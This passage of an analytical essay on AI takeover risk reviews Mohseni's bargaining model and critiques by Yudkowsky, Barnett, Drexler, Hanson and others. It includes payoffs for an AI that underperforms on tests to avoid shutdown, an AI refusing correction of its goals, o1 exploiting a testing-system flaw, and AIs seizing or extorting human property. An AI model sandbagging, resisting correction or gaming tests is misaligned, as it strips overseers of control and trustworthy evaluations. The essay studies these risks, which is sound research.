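$$\alpha\,b_H>(1-\alpha)\,\kappa x_h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha>\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h+b_H}$$

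This bound holds however the two sides bargain. Giving people a larger share doesn't get around it, because each extra unit benefits them less while the AI gives up just as much. With s = 4, the AI must put a weight of at least 0.80 on people at a capability of 10, and at least 0.975 at a capability of 100.

If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the exact requirement is

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+u_H'(x_h)}$$

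where u′<sub>H</sub>(x<sub>h</sub>) is how fast people's payoff rises with their share at the point where they have just regained their baseline. For the payoff function used here, this equals s/e, or about 1.47 at s = 4. The requirement is then 0.87 at a capability of 10 and 0.986 at 100.

These figures rise because the AI's capability grows while people's productivity stays at 4. If s always equals κ, the requirement is 1/(1 + 1/e), or about 0.73, at every level of capability. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that people's needs will shrink that fast, because there is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a human body needs.

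The numbers also depend on the units. Suppose the AI makes paperclips and has a capability of 100. If we count its output in boxes of ten, its capability is 10 and the minimum weight falls from 0.975 to 0.80, although nothing about the AI or the world has changed. A weight of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean "90% aligned". Mohseni's only numerical claim about care is that, in any fixed units, the minimum weight approaches 1 as capability grows.

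That claim needs what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to what the unit is worth to people at their baseline. This is a stronger condition than always wanting more. An AI that values the logarithm of its output always wants more, since each doubling is worth the same to it, but it does not meet the condition. Because ln(κ(1 − x)) equals ln κ + ln(1 − x), greater capability only adds a constant and does not increase the value the AI places on people's share. At s = 4 and with full bargaining power, this AI needs a weight of about 0.48 at any capability.

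Mohseni tested the premise by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. When independence, bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all high, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't. The exact figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, but the gap shows how much the case for near-perfect alignment depends on this one assumption.

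An AI may also care about something that only partly tracks how people are doing, such as their reported satisfaction. If half of what it counts as human welfare doesn't change with people's actual payoff, a nominal weight of 0.9 on human welfare is equivalent to a weight of 0.82.

### Before the AI becomes independent

People might foresee the danger and stop the AI's development while they still can. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. If people halt development, both sides keep the first period's deal. If they continue, they bargain again with a more capable AI, which can't commit itself in advance. This is the problem of shifting power that Goldstein described, and it can lead people to halt even when some later deal would have been better for both sides.

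In Mohseni's example, people wastefully halt an AI that doesn't care about them in 65% of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power. If the AI puts a weight of 0.8 on people, the figure rises to 86%, because the AI gives them a better deal today and they have more to lose by going on. The figure falls to 43% at a weight of 0.99 and reaches zero only at about 0.998. People would never halt wastefully if the AI could commit to giving them a future share, but the commitment must bind an AI that may later be able to outwit its enforcers. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up such commitments early, while people still have something to bargain with.

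People also need to know when to stop an AI. If they stop every AI that proves highly capable, a capable AI that wants to keep running does better by failing the test on purpose, even if it cares about people. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, evaluators catch 30% of the AIs that hide their abilities, and the effort of hiding subtracts 1. Hiding is then worth 6 on average, while an honest AI is stopped and gets 0. As long as highly capable AIs are fairly rare, people keep trusting low scores, and all the capable AIs hide. People then can't infer bad goals from underperformance on a test, or harmlessness from a good score.

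AIs exist in many versions, and some spread faster than others. Suppose caring versions leave a quarter of their resources to people, uncaring versions leave nothing, and each version grows in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch 60% of the uncaring AIs and take half of what each one has, uncaring versions lose an average of 30% of their resources. This is more than the 25% that caring versions give up, so the uncaring versions grow more slowly and die out. If monitors catch only 40%, the average loss is 20%, and the uncaring versions take over.

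If the monitors are AIs from the same population, the 60% detection rate falls as uncaring AIs become more common. Once uncaring AIs make up more than a sixth of the population, the caring ones can't recover. Generosity makes this worse because the more an AI gives people, the larger the penalty must be to protect it from less generous rivals.

One well-aligned AI can't make up for the others. When AIs care about people to different degrees, those that care less leave the giving to those that care more, which then grow more slowly. If any AI with resources gives people less than the required weight, people's share eventually drops to their baseline level or below.

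This argument assumes that AIs which keep more resources spread faster, but today developers and customers largely decide which models get copied. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a model, or a customer's decision to leave it, as a penalty, so selection today may well favour AIs that treat people decently. That could change if AIs became better at hiding what they do.

An AI may depend heavily on people in general without depending on any particular group. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. A group has leverage only if the AI can't get what it needs elsewhere, as when one coalition controls the supply of chips.

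In Mohseni's example, the 5% of people who control what the AI needs stay above their baseline until its independence reaches 0.92, even if it doesn't care about them at all. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them with a weight of 0.81 when it is only half independent. This difference comes from Mohseni's assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they matched the small group on both, they would need no care from the AI at that point. But if the assumption is right, people could be better off on average than before AI while most are worse off, and controls on chips would protect most people only if the chips' owners cared about them.

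### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

In the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that AIs will have less reason to harm people as people lose influence. Hardly anyone has a reason to fight hunter-gatherers today, because they almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, their opponents would have a reason to fight them. An AI may likewise find it easier to eliminate people once they no longer matter to the economy, but it also has less to gain by doing so.

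Barnett considers the objection that AIs might treat people as we treat wild animals, which we often kill when we clear forests, even if they pose no threat to us. He expects people to fare better because they can negotiate and make agreements, and may upgrade their own abilities. He also thinks AIs may protect weaker agents because each AI could one day be the weaker one, much as people who expect to grow old support norms that protect the elderly.

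Mohseni agrees with part of this. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, then δ is zero. People no longer gain anything from the AI, but they keep their payoff of 0.63 when bargaining fails. So whether people end up worse off than before depends on whether the AI wants what they have. The AI could hurt them without violence by outbidding them for land and energy.

Hunter-gatherers can be harmless and still live on valuable land. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives the example of Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily more profitable to Europeans than the land they lived on.

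People may also want more than resources. If they value being able to correct the AI, it must accept correction, which might make it give up its goal. Suppose that full control would let people change the AI's goal with probability ρ, that the goal as pursued under the deal is worth g to the AI, and that people put a weight of c on control. If the AI has all the bargaining power and no amount of consumption can make up for losing all control, people stay above their baseline only if

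$$\alpha\ge\frac{\rho g}{\rho g+c}$$

With g = 1 and c = 0.5, the AI needs a weight of 0.5 if correction works half the time and 0.67 if it always works. The better people's oversight works, the more the AI has to care before it will accept being overseen. This holds even for an AI with modest goals, which might feed and house everyone using few resources and still refuse to let anybody change it.

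### Four and a half parts in ten billion

Yudkowsky, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, disputes the claim that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space is so rich in resources. The Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't make him want to pay. People could trade something useful for the sunlight only if the AI couldn't get the same thing elsewhere using fewer resources.

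Mohseni's formula supports this for an AI that values every unit of resources equally. The result depends on κx<sub>h</sub>, the output the AI gives up to keep people at their baseline. If the AI's resources grow two-billion-fold, the share that people need shrinks by that factor while the AI's total output grows by it, so κx<sub>h</sub> stays the same. An AI that needed a weight of at least 0.80 to leave people a quarter of the Earth's resources still needs at least 0.80 to leave them the same amount once it has the resources of a solar system.

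Because the Sun gives off so much energy, the AI that values the logarithm of its output would lose almost nothing by giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy. A weight on people of about one part in a billion would be enough for it to leave them that share, though with a weight of exactly zero it would still take everything. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that a little care would make a large difference. He notes that 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, would keep everyone's body running if something wanted to do that, but he denies that developers know how to make an AI want it.

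Yudkowsky also expects at least some AIs to use all the sunlight they can get. One reason is that a company would consider an AI that settled in the woods with one solar panel a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them tenacious in general, as OpenAI's o1 model was during a security test in 2024. The model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. It found a flaw in the testing system, started the program itself and made it output the answer.

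The o1 episode is good evidence that an AI can be persistent, but weaker evidence that it would want unlimited resources. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. An AI could pursue a closed-ended goal as stubbornly as o1 did and then stop. In his more technical arguments, Yudkowsky replies that a lazy AI might build helpers that aren't lazy, because that is easiest. He also argues that if training gives an AI a messy goal with a hundred parts, at least one of them will probably benefit from a little more energy. The second argument seems stronger to me, since a single open-ended part is enough to make resources useful without limit. But it doesn't show that this part would outweigh whatever care for people is among the other ninety-nine.

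### When there is much more to share

Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, is more hopeful about growth. His argument concerns rivals in general, including companies and states. They compete directly when dividing a fixed stock, but if they expect the total to grow enormously, getting a good share of the growth matters much more than getting the largest share.

Suppose two rivals each hold half of all resources, and each one's utility is the logarithm of what it holds. The table shows how much one rival's utility would rise from today's level.

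| Growth in the total | Even split | Taking 90% | Odds needed to justify a grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% |

The last column assumes that a rival whose grab fails keeps only what it has today. A risky grab can be worthwhile if the total grows by half, but if it grows a thousandfold, the rival would be risking an immense gain for a slightly larger one. If failure meant ruin, the rival would need an even better chance of success to justify the attempt.

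The extra utility from taking 90% instead of half is 0.59 in both rows, so growth makes a grab less attractive only because a failed grab loses more utility. Drexler acknowledges that logarithms treat every doubling alike, but argues that most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about getting 200 million dollars a year instead of 100 million. He also says the rivals must see the future as one big decision, because a long series of small ones would bring back the incentives of slow growth. He grants that some people want power over others, which growth doesn't satisfy.

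This reasoning applies to an AI that no longer needs people only if the AI gets diminishing returns from resources and has a real chance of losing a fight. An AI that is certain to win risks nothing by taking 90% of the resources, or all of them.

Developers might be able to close the first gap. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that extra resources soon become almost worthless to them, whatever their final goals are. One suggested rule values w dollars at

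$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$$

which has the same form as people's payoff in Mohseni's model. Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. About 394 dollars is enough to make it cooperate. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe. Training can also go too far in this direction, because an AI that is even more averse to risk would rather steal 10 dollars with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

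Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) considers wants that training may produce by accident, such as a desire for high scores. Developers could grant these as long as they don't catch the AI misbehaving, much as most societies try to make sure nobody has to steal to eat. The danger is that the AI may have other wants too. If 90% of its unwanted motivation is easy to satisfy and the rest is a desire for power, satisfying the 90% leaves the desire for power to drive its behavior.

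Neither proposal solves the problem of an AI that is sure of victory. Forethought says that a deal requires the AI to think it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully, and Redwood Research says that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still pose a high risk of taking control. Under Forethought's rule, the value of another dollar becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so an AI with nothing to lose would still take that dollar. Both proposals aim mainly at earlier and weaker AIs, which could help people make later AIs care.

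### Law without leverage

The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni also discusses, thinks that shared values matter less than a law everyone accepts. Under such a law, people could retire and live on income from what they own, even if AIs had no use for their work.

In Mohseni's model, property could be so valuable because the AI's cost of conflict, γ, includes any resources the AI would fail to get if bargaining broke down, not just harm from weapons. Suppose the AI is fully independent and cares nothing for people, but people can keep 38% of the resources whatever happens. Without the AI's technology, that share gives them a payoff of 0.32, and the AI gets the other 62%. People could sell the AI 8% of the resources in return for technology that makes their remaining 30% four times as productive. The AI would then have 70%, and people's payoff would be 0.70, which is more than the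 0.63 they had before AI.

Both sides do better than they would in a breakdown, even though the AI neither needs people nor cares about them. This isn't a partnership in Mohseni's sense, because the AI would do even better if people didn't exist and it had everything. But the bargain would satisfy most people who ask whether AI will leave them worse off. It works because the AI can't take the 38%. Mohseni's more pessimistic results come from setting γ to zero, which means the AI can take that share.

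Something therefore has to protect people's property from an AI stronger than they are. Mohseni replies to Hanson that the enforcer would have to be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose have the same problem once the AI has nothing more to gain from trading with people.

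The law might also survive because AIs with different goals would need some way to settle their own disputes, and if the same rules protected people, breaking them might be dangerous for everyone. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated Barnett, doubts this, because AIs that don't care about people could agree to take what people own while still respecting each other's property, and the AIs would all gain. People could try to buy them off, but as people had less to offer and less power to resist, the terms would get worse, until the AIs offered only a painless death in return for not fighting back.

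Barnett answers that AIs would create so much new wealth that even extortion probably wouldn't leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed. He expects people to be able to afford a comfortable retirement. Both outcomes are possible if AIs have reasons to leave people part of the new wealth, but extra wealth alone doesn't limit what an extortionist can demand. Byrnes's AIs could take the new wealth along with the old, unless people could keep some of it out of their reach or the AIs cared enough to leave it.
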